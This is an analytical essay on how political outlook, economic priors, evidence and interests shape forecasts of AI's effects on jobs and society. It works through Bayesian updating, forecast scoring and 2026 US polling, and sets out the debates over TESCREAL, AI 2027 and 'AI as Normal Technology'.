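# How ideology shapes forecasts of AI outcomes, and what past technology predictions reveal

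## How a political outlook can enter a forecast, and how to tell

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society differ widely, even among experts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. An analysis from the same year, using a simulation called the Wharton Budget Model, estimated that AI would add a total of only 1.5% to economic output by 2035. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures to show how wide the range is.

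People who make and read AI forecasts also disagree about how well markets work, what governments can manage, and how much inequality a society should accept. These political disagreements may be connected to their disagreements about AI. Political loyalty could be distorting how they judge the evidence. They could also be relying on beliefs about how economies behave, which are part of a political outlook and which a sensible forecaster would use. Distinguishing distortion from sensible use of these beliefs takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

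### Ideology, priors and forecasts

In everyday talk, "ideology" is mostly an insult. Jost, Nosek and Gosling (2008), in *Ideology*, trace the word to Antoine Destutt de Tracy, a French philosopher of the late eighteenth century who used it to mean a science of ideas. Marx and Engels later used it both neutrally, for any coherent system of belief, and critically, for propaganda that distorts people's picture of their society. The critical sense is poorly suited to studying forecasts, because anyone who uses it has already decided that the beliefs are distorted. In the neutral sense, ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how society works and how it should be ordered.

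That definition has a descriptive part and a prescriptive part, as does the one that *Ideology and narrative economics* (Volchik, 2024) takes from the economist Douglass North. In North's definition, ideologies are shared mental models that a group uses both to interpret its surroundings and to prescribe how to order them. Beliefs about how society works should influence a forecast, but beliefs about how it should be ordered should not, because wanting an outcome does not make it likelier unless the forecaster has the power to bring it about.

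Researchers usually measure ideology by party, by where people place themselves on a left–right line, or by separate scales for economic and social questions. Jost and colleagues argue that the left–right line mainly captures attitudes towards social change and inequality, and that it predicts a great deal about a person, though they add that it is not the only sensible way to describe political views. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) notes that the political label people choose often does not match their views on policy. For forecasts about jobs and growth, the economic scale is probably the most relevant. According to *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (2021), people at its left end prefer equality and accept regulation of markets, while people at its right end prefer self-responsibility. A single left–right line would place someone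 who is traditional about family life but wants tight control of large companies in the middle, alongside people who hold neither view.

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. Economic priors are the beliefs a person holds, before looking at AI, about how well markets, firms, unions and governments adjust to change. They influence forecasts most when there is little data. Denzau and North, in *Shared Mental Models*, distinguish risk from uncertainty. In the usual sense of those words, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the odds are known, while someone forecasting the long-run effects of AI, an unprecedented technology, clearly faces uncertainty. Under uncertainty, they argue, people act partly on "myths, dogmas, ideologies and 'half-baked' theories".

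A forecast is a statement that events can show to be right or wrong, ideally with a probability and a date. "US labour-force participation, now about 62%, will be below 58% at the end of 2032" is much easier to score than "AI will hollow out the middle class". A valuation is a judgement of how good or bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. Ordinary survey questions often mix the two. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) gives the example of asking which party is best able to manage the economy. Two voters can agree on everything each party would do and still answer differently, because one cares about unemployment and the other about interest rates. The question "How worried are you about AI and jobs?" also mixes what people expect with how bad they think it would be.

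### Three steps inside a forecast about AI

Most statements about the future of AI combine answers to three questions: how capable AI will become, what would follow from that, and how good or bad the results would be. Karger and colleagues use a similar division, but their last question is about the best policy response, which depends on values as well as forecasts.

Forecasters who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A capability can exist inside one company before it reaches widely used products, and can reach those products well before it shows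 up in national statistics. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, since software travels over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Forecasters have to judge how much of the earlier delay will apply to AI.

Outlook can enter at each step. On capability, a person who distrusts large companies may discount what AI firms say about their own progress, and a person who expects heavy regulation may expect it to slow research. Economic priors directly shape forecasts of effects. Someone who thinks labour markets create new work about as fast as machines remove old work will expect a capable AI to change jobs more than it destroys them. Even economists without partisan motives differ widely. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron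 Acemoglu puts AI's near-term addition to annual productivity growth at around 0.07 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.5 to 1.3. Much of the difference depends on how many tasks firms could profitably hand to machines. Outlook is a legitimate part of valuation, because people are entitled to care more about equality or more about growth. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still draw different conclusions, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

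Some arithmetic shows how much the middle step can matter. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a 60% chance that by 2035 AI will be able to do most office work as cheaply and reliably as people. Anna trusts labour markets to adjust and puts the chance of large job losses, given such AI, at 20%. Ben does not, and puts it at 70%. Each of these is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. If neither expects large losses without such AI, the overall forecasts are:

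- Anna: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12%
- Ben: 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%

The 30-point gap comes entirely from what they think would follow, and none of it from what they think of the technology. (If both allowed a 5% chance of large losses even without advanced AI, that would add 0.40 × 0.05, or two points, to each total and leave the gap alone.)

The same arithmetic can hide a disagreement. Clara puts the chance of advanced AI at only 20%, but the chance of large job losses, given such AI, at 60%. Her overall forecast is 12%, the same as Anna's, and a pollster who asked only about job losses would count the two as agreeing. If advanced AI then arrived, Anna's forecast would rise to 20% and Clara's to 60%. Karger and colleagues ask economists and other groups for conditional forecasts partly to avoid this problem. Valuations can also differ when forecasts match. A fourth person could share Ben's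 42% and welcome the job losses, expecting shorter working lives and a generous public income.

### How honest readers can move apart

Different starting points don't prove that forecasters are biased. Honest people also won't necessarily move closer together as evidence comes in, at least not right away.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve clerical employment by 2040, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. A new study then reports a result that is three times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, both should multiply their odds by three. Anna's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, and Ben's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50, although both read the study correctly and gave it the same weight.

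The gap between Anna and Ben then narrows if more evidence of this kind arrives. A second, independent study of equal strength takes Anna to 50% and Ben to 90%, and a third takes them to 75% and 96%. David also began at 10%, but he dislikes the conclusion, dismisses each study and stays at 10%. After one study he and Anna are 15 points apart and would look much alike in a poll, but after three they are 65 points apart.

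After working through models of this kind, the political scientist John Bullock concluded that "disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias." *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) goes further, showing that two people with opposing priors can each become more confident in their own view after seeing the same data, without either making a mistake. This can happen when the meaning of the data depends on some other belief. Suppose a report finds that AI has raised output per worker by a fifth in accounting firms. Someone who thinks cheaper accounting will bring in many new customers may take it as evidence that firms will hire more accountants, while someone who thinks demand for accounting is more or less fixed may take it as evidence that they will need fewer.

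Gerber and Green give a fairly strict test for whether David's reading is biased. Honest learners can start from different priors, judge outcomes by different criteria, and trust different sources. But if two people were equally unsure beforehand, and gave the source equal credit before knowing what it had found, the findings must move them by the same amount. David can dismiss the studies if he already had reason to think their methods worthless, but not if he finds fault with the methods only after reading the conclusion.

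Their model also shows why a single reaction settles so little. Suppose a person has a best estimate of some quantity and then sees a new finding. On Bayes' rule (with bell-shaped uncertainty around both numbers),

new estimate = old estimate + w × (finding − old estimate)

where w is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. The surer people are of their old estimate, the smaller w is and the less they move. Gerber and Green represent selective perception by shrinking unwelcome findings towards a neutral value before they enter the sum.

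Suppose Anna and David both expect AI to remove 4% of jobs by 2035, and a study puts the figure at 10%. Anna is quite sure of her estimate, so she gives the study a weight w of one quarter and moves to 5.5%. David is less sure, and his w of one half should take him to 7%. But he dislikes the finding and treats the 10% as if it were 7%, so he also ends at 5.5%. Nobody could tell from that number which of them was biased. Now suppose the study had instead found a net gain in jobs of 2%, which is equally far from 4% in the other direction. Anna would move down to 2.5%, the same 1.5 points as before. David, who doesn't mind this finding, would move the full 3 points, to 1%. His bias shows up as the difference between his two responses, so a researcher needs evidence in both directions to detect it.

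Another warning sign is that a person can predict which way their own opinion will drift. On the standard account, people's current opinion should equal their best estimate of where the evidence will leave them. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance can expect a study to change that number, but if they expect it to raise the number on average, their estimate should already be higher. Yet people do seem able to predict such shifts, for instance that years among like-minded colleagues will make them more convinced of what those colleagues think. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst agrees that this breaks the standard rules, whatever the differences in background beliefs or trust, but he argues that the rules are wrong and that predictable drift can be rational. That dispute is still open, so predictable drift is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it.

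### Scoring a forecast once the answer is in

Once events settle a question, we can check a forecast more directly by comparing it with the outcome. Much of the method comes from weather forecasting, where forecasts can be checked daily. The World Meteorological Organization hosts a guide to it by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Forecasters are well calibrated at the 70% level if events they give a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

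The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Signed error is the average forecast minus the average outcome. It is positive when a forecaster overestimates and negative when they underestimate. For questions about political outlook, it is the most informative of these measures. Suppose four people each forecast whether ten different occupations will shrink, and four of the ten do.

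| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 70% for every occupation | +0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unworried | 10% for every occupation | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Base-rate | 40% for every occupation | 0 | 0.24 |
| Erratic | 80% for five that survived, 0% for the other five | 0 | 0.72 |

The alarmed and unworried forecasters have identical Brier scores but opposite errors, so comparing only their accuracy would miss the political pattern. Comparing only signed error would miss how poor the erratic forecaster's predictions are, because the mistakes cancel and the average signed error is zero.

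A forecaster who is too optimistic about the economy under one party's presidents and too pessimistic under the other's could have an average error of zero, so researchers have to compute signed error separately for each situation. The Joint Working Group also warns that good Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. A person who gives a 0% chance to each of a hundred events, two of which happen, scores 0.02 without showing any skill. A fair test compares a forecaster's score with that of someone who knew only the base rate.

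### Three tests

This suggests three ways to look for ideology's influence on AI forecasts: checking whether forecasters' political outlook predicts their forecasts, whether it distorts how they handle evidence, and whether it produces errors in a predictable direction.

Surveys can test whether people's political outlook predicts their forecasts. Researchers ask people about their politics and expectations, then compute the partisan gap, which is the difference between rival parties' supporters in the share giving a particular answer. A gap alone cannot show that politics caused it. Suppose 70% of office workers and 30% of manual workers expect AI to cut jobs, whatever their party. If office workers make up three-quarters of one party's supporters and one-quarter of the other's, and the rest are manual workers, then 60% of the first party's supporters and 40% of the second's will expect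 job cuts. This 20-point gap is a composition effect, caused by the parties' different mixes of workers, and it disappears when researchers compare people in the same kind of work.

A partisan gap also doesn't show that people believe what they told the pollster. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) points out that respondents to a factual question may believe one answer and give another to support their party, which researchers call expressive responding. Some answers are little more than guesses. Bullock, interviewed for Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, says that with even slight encouragement to answer "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses". These findings concern questions with known answers, which forecasts don't yet have. That may leave more room for guessing and expressive responding, though this is conjecture. Even if a gap survives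 all these checks, we would expect one from honest people with different economic priors.

Experiments can test whether people's outlook distorts how they handle evidence. People are suspected of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, and the good ones follow Gerber and Green's rule of comparing people who started equally unsure and trusted the source equally. But if researchers give everyone the same study, they will miss people who reason well about what they read but read only one side. They also learn little about who is right. David will look wise for being stubborn if clerical jobs hold up, and Anna could update correctly from a bad prior and still be wrong in 2040.

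Only a record of resolved forecasts can show whether the errors run in a predictable direction, such as optimists about markets regularly expecting too few job losses. But the record can't show why. Lopsided errors may come from wishful thinking, from a reasonable theory that happened to fail, or even from a deliberate choice. The Joint Working Group notes that overforecasting a rare event can be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. A campaigner who gives a high probability of AI catastrophe may be doing the same thing as a warning. It is also hard to get many independent forecasts to test. A hundred predictions that the internet would strengthen democracy are not a hundred independent trials, because a single historical development could make most of them wrong.

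AI forecasts have almost no track record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on an unprecedented change decades away. The closest substitute is what people with different political outlooks predicted about earlier technologies, since we now know how those predictions turned out.

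## Four explanations of why people forecast different AI futures

People in the AI debate often try to explain their opponents' forecasts as well as rebut them. Some think the forecasts mainly express ideology. Others think they come from evidence and causal models, with politics playing a small part. A third group agrees that political outlook shapes forecasts and thinks it should, because an outlook contains knowledge about how institutions behave. A fourth group explains forecasts by the forecasters' employers, investments and occupations. All four explanations could be partly true, but they imply different results from surveys, experiments and track records.

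### Ideology

The best-known ideological explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They look for a shared creed behind the technical work, much as Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* (1995) did for the internet industry. In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists extend that hope to outer space and to minds very unlike ours, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

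In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the movements share a vision of a future with material abundance, extremely long lives and trillions of people living among the stars. In this vision, the most direct route to that future is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Someone who expects this much from AGI has a strong reason to build it, but also to fear it, since a hostile AGI would destroy the same future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thinks AGI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to build it as fast as possible. Torres places both men in the same worldview. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective accelerationists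 and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

Gebru and Torres later made the case in an academic paper. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about funding and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements share discriminatory attitudes, a preoccupation with IQ, and a quasi-religious expectation of paradise or doom. They also say that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. They accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these beliefs, but argue that the beliefs still drive the race to build it.

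This partly explains why one group of people took superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) seriously when hardly anyone else did, and why hopes of paradise and fears of extinction so often occur together. It explains less well why Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who share the hopes, give such different odds. We also can't judge whether a belief is true from its origins.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that ideology shapes his opponents' views. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He traces many of the campaign's ideas to communism, and thinks resentment has given the people who hold them mistaken values. He promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted.

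Gebru and Torres group Andreessen with people who warn of extinction, while Andreessen groups those people with tech ethicists, who work in Gebru's field. At least one of these groupings must be a poor guide to what people expect from AI, and an outsider can't tell which from the accusations alone.

Andreessen's own forecasts rest on economic priors that he states openly. He argues that in a properly free market, comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology. Under this principle, even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, but that doesn't guarantee the others good pay. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 40 customer calls in an hour, while a worker can write one report or answer 20 calls. The AI gives up two and a half reports for each call it answers, and the worker gives up only a twentieth of a report,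 so the worker should answer the calls. But if an hour of AI costs $2, each call costs 5 cents, and nobody will pay the worker more than $1 an hour to answer 20 of them. If an hour of AI costs $20, the most anyone will pay the worker is $10 an hour.

So the worker will have something useful to do, but whether it pays a living wage depends on how scarce computing is. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, before robots in the supply chain eventually bring the price down. If Patel is right, the ceiling on the worker's wage would rise for a while and then fall. Andreessen would therefore need to forecast the price of computing to support his confidence about jobs, and the manifesto doesn't include such a forecast.

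Andreessen also says that his philosophy is material rather than political, and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) persuasively rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto names socialism and central planning as enemies and looks forward to a population of 50 billion people or more.

A milder version of the ideological explanation does not involve bad faith. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the idea of AGI is value-laden, because people's political and ethical commitments shape what they count as intelligence and what they want from an intelligent machine. Two forecasters who both give AGI a 50% chance by 2035 may therefore be forecasting different events.

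### Evidence and causal models

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of Gebru and Torres's description. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as those about voting and free speech, and nobody would use those to explain why they disagree. Brennan thinks the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years. Brennan adds that many effective altruists accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism.

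Defenders of this explanation can also point to people whose forecasts have led them to support policies their politics would normally rule out. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a post on LessWrong, explains why some libertarians want the government to regulate AI. Many libertarians oppose regulation because of its consequences, above all slower technological progress and economic growth. Libertarians who expect a particular technology to kill everyone can hold this view and still want that technology regulated. They expect government to be slow and clumsy, and they want the resulting delay so that researchers have time to solve the technical problem.

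Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety research institute and writes under the username So8res, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023). He argues that in a saner world AI companies would have to buy insurance against causing an apocalypse, with premiums high enough to make reckless behaviour unaffordable. This is close to the ordinary libertarian principle that people shouldn't impose risks on others without paying for them.

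The LessWrong post also contains an example, credited to Drake Thomas, of a pessimist who would still reject regulation. Without government action, this person expects AI in ten years, with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a good outcome led by a technology company. With government action they expect AI in 20 years and a better chance, 20%, that someone can control it. But they also think that if someone can control it, there is a 75% chance of an authoritarian dystopia. The chance of a good outcome with regulation is then

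0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

which is half what it was without. The technical problem is twice as likely to be solved, and this person's expectations about government outweigh that. So even in an argument meant to show forecasts overriding politics, beliefs about institutions decide what the forecaster wants to do.

These libertarians' willingness to ask for something they normally dislike is some evidence that they mean what they say. It is weaker evidence about why they believe it, because many of them also have technical training, move in the same social circles and have spent years reading the same essays about superintelligence. Gebru and Torres could say that these libertarians have let one ideology overrule another. A left–right scale wouldn't detect that, because it doesn't measure beliefs about posthuman futures.

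There is also a selection problem. The post reports that among people asking for regulation, libertarians tend to be more pessimistic than the others. A commenter points out that this could happen even if libertarians in general were no more pessimistic than anyone else. Suppose that in both groups, estimates of the chance of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Non-libertarians ask for regulation once their estimate passes 10%, but libertarians, who dislike regulation, wait until theirs passes 50%. The average estimate will then be 55% among non-libertarian advocates and 75% among libertarian advocates. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias. It doesn't refute the main argument, since a strong belief is still overcoming a political aversion, but it means we can't use the libertarians who ask for regulation to infer how libertarianism affects the forecasts of those who don't.

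Another commenter was less charitable, saying that people expect professed values to give way most of the time, so there is nothing to explain. The post relies on its author's acquaintances. Its author guesses that non-libertarians are the largest group of advocates, which fits surveys of effective altruists.

A dispute between two small groups of researchers gives this explanation better support. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly make themselves superintelligent. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups met at a workshop that July and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, but found none. They then wrote a joint statement, *Common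 Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that if, within a decade, anyone builds and deploys "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, events will not be normal at all. They mostly disagree about whether that will happen. The *AI 2027* group thinks automated research will remove most obstacles, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress needs slow feedback from the real world. This is a causal disagreement, and people can hold either view whatever their politics.

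The *AI 2027* group has also moved its forecasts further past 2027. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025 their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, a change they attributed to events since publication and improvements to their model. A forecaster who only protected a favoured conclusion would be unlikely to make these revisions. The revisions don't prove that the group reasoned well, because nobody has worked out how far each piece of news should have moved the forecasts.

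### Outlook as knowledge about institutions

The economist Thomas Sowell gave a general account of how political outlooks produce expectations in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). He argued that the same people keep opposing each other on logically unrelated questions, such as military spending and drug laws, because they start from different "visions", or senses of how the world works that come before any worked-out theory. In the constrained vision, human beings have limited knowledge and limited goodness, and no reform will change that much. Useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and prices, customs and laws put it to use better than any planner could. In the unconstrained vision, reason can greatly improve both people and institutions, and those who know the most should lead.

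Sowell saw visions as necessary rather than as mere prejudice, because nobody has time to investigate everything. The theories people build on a vision can still be tested against facts. This would justify relying on outlook in the middle step of an AI forecast, the step from what AI can do to what follows. Someone who has spent 30 years watching government departments buy computer systems knows something about how fast government will adopt AI, even if they describe what they know as a political opinion.

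It is less clear which forecast each vision supports. Andreessen says he holds the constrained vision, and its trust in markets fits his optimism about jobs. But the constrained vision also includes distrust of concentrated power, which could lead someone to worry about whoever controls the most capable AI. And if the most valuable knowledge is scattered and tacit, a very intelligent machine might achieve less than either Andreessen or Yudkowsky expects.

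Narayanan and Kapoor come close to that last position, though not through Sowell. They call their thesis a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they openly call it a worldview. They think worldviews consist of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, ways of finding things out, predictions and possibly values. The core of theirs is a long causal chain. Developers must turn a capable model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must then change to make room for it. Each step can happen only so fast, and better models don't remove the limits on the later steps. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

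*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, shows how much outlook can affect the interpretation of the same facts. Both groups discuss a finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to hospitals, where one company's tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases and where caution slows adoption. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

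Both sides know something about institutions. AI can enter medicine through a hospital's purchasing committee or through a doctor with a phone, and a forecaster has to judge which route will matter more. Some evidence suggests that this judgment is the difficult part of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was strikingly accurate on the technology, but that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has acknowledged.

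Declaring a worldview can make a forecast harder to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their thesis. They decline to write scenarios for particular years because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the rival worldview. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, calls many of their points about slow adoption and unreliable systems good, but objects that they make them with "the implicit intention of minimizing the impact of AI".

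Narayanan and Kapoor have nevertheless made some predictions that could be proved wrong. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They accept that if they are wrong, their whole view will probably be wrong.

### Interests and social position

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, asks in *The AGI Mythology* who benefits when people believe a forecast. It argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. In its view, this helps the companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. Gebru and Torres argue that a company that talks about extinction can present itself as a safety organisation while selling unsafe products. Torres still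 thinks the profit motive is only part of the explanation.

This explanation can account for why companies advertise the dangers of their own products, which otherwise looks odd. A commenter on the LessWrong post about libertarians suggests that an AI company might support regulation in general so that it seems reasonable when it opposes a specific bill. Writers on the right make similar arguments. Blaze Media's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* describes warnings about rogue AI and mass unemployment as a way to scare voters into accepting rules that favour established companies.

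Forecasters can have reputations at stake as well as money. Academics build reputations on their subject being important, or on being sensible and not getting carried away. A forecaster's occupation is harder to interpret because it brings knowledge as well as interests. A translator who expects AI to destroy translation jobs has an obvious stake in the question, but has probably also seen fees fall.

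Financial interest does not easily explain why some employees of AI companies ask for AI to slow down. According to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of leading AI companies had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, 267 of them anonymous. Clark describes it as a request for the US government to help them pace AI progress. Many such employees own shares whose value probably depends on rapid progress, so if they were simply following their financial interest, they would have kept quiet. A defender of the interest explanation could answer that a slowdown imposed by government would also bind competitors and might keep new ones out. That may be true, but if optimism is taken as evidence that people are selling AI and pessimism as evidence that they are shutting out rivals, the explanation fits any forecast and so can't explain why people make the ones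 they do. Its defenders need to specify beforehand which forecasts a given interest will produce.

### Worry and hope on both left and right

Political labels alone are a poor guide to who worries about AI. On the right, Andreessen is confident that there will always be enough work. *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, an article on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites technologists who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. It predicts that people will counter malicious uses partly with AI itself, much as spam filters counter spam. AI policy writer Dean Ball says in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he is a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and regards the state as a tragic necessity.

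National conservatives are often much more worried. At their conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment caused by AI. Another speaker, a psychology professor, argued that superintelligence would be disastrous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and called for a worldwide end to its development. The writer for Blaze Media distrusts regulation as much as Andreessen does, but thinks job losses are probably inevitable.

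The left is divided too. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, an interview with Torres for the British socialist magazine *Tribune*, Midlane (2025) assumes that the modern left sees large technology companies as deeply dystopian. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* has also featured Torres on one of its podcasts. Yet Aaron Bastani, a British socialist, argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that automation could free people from work if they owned its benefits in common. And in a poll taken before the 2024 US election and discussed by Blaze Media, 66% of Democrats expected AI advances to benefit them personally.

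Some of these people may all expect machines to do most of the work but judge that outcome differently. The psychology professor objected that without jobs husbands would no longer be breadwinners and families would depend on the state. A trade unionist might expect the same job losses but object that the machines' owners would keep the proceeds. Bastani would welcome much of the automation but change who owns the machines.

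Policy coalitions can be just as misleading. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that members of the *AI 2027* group want an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years. They hope it would reduce the risks of losing control of AI, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, so a labour activist who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still support much of the deal.

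### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ most clearly on what predicts a person's forecast, how forecasts change in response to news, and whether a political outlook helps or hurts accuracy.

| Explanation | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Political gaps remain among people with similar jobs and education, and forecasters resist unwelcome findings | People respond equally to welcome and unwelcome findings |
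| Evidence and causal models | People who agree about capabilities and bottlenecks make similar forecasts, whatever their politics | Large political gaps remain among people with the same information and the same causal model |
| Knowledge of institutions | Outlook predicts forecasts of social effects better than forecasts of capability, and improves accuracy on the former | Forecasts that draw on an outlook do no better than base rates |
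| Interests and position | Employer, investments and occupation predict forecasts better than party does | Forecasts stay the same when people's interests change |

If Gebru and Torres's version of the ideological explanation is right, people attached to the TESCREAL movements should give higher probabilities than others to both utopia and extinction, wherever they stand on a left–right scale. A survey that measured only party affiliation would miss this pattern.

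Interests are hard to separate from beliefs, because people choose their jobs partly based on their beliefs. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to join an AI company, so its employees' forecasts could differ from everyone else's even if their salaries had no influence. Following the same people as they change jobs would be more informative than comparing different people at one time. Comparing their public forecasts with their anonymous ones would also help.

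Ideology and knowledge of institutions are even harder to tell apart. Under either explanation, people with different politics would disagree about what a capable AI would do to jobs or elections, even when they agree about the technology. If forecasters handled new evidence fairly, that would count against the ideology explanation, but supporting the knowledge explanation would also require accurate forecasts.

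## Party, ideology and what the public expects from AI

Opinion polls in the United States now show signs that politics shapes forecasts of AI. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on nearly every polling question about AI. But the gap ranged from zero to 24 percentage points depending on the question, and three years earlier there had been no gap or Republicans had been more worried.

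### Forecasts and judgements in the American polls

One of the widest party gaps appears in the September 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Like answers about worry, these answers combine how likely people think a harm is with how bad they think it would be.

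Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico in mid-September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's gave one of those three answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

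Harris and Trump voters disagreed slightly more about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause in AI development and 28% wanted development to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. Some Trump voters may accept the danger but care more about staying ahead of other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China.

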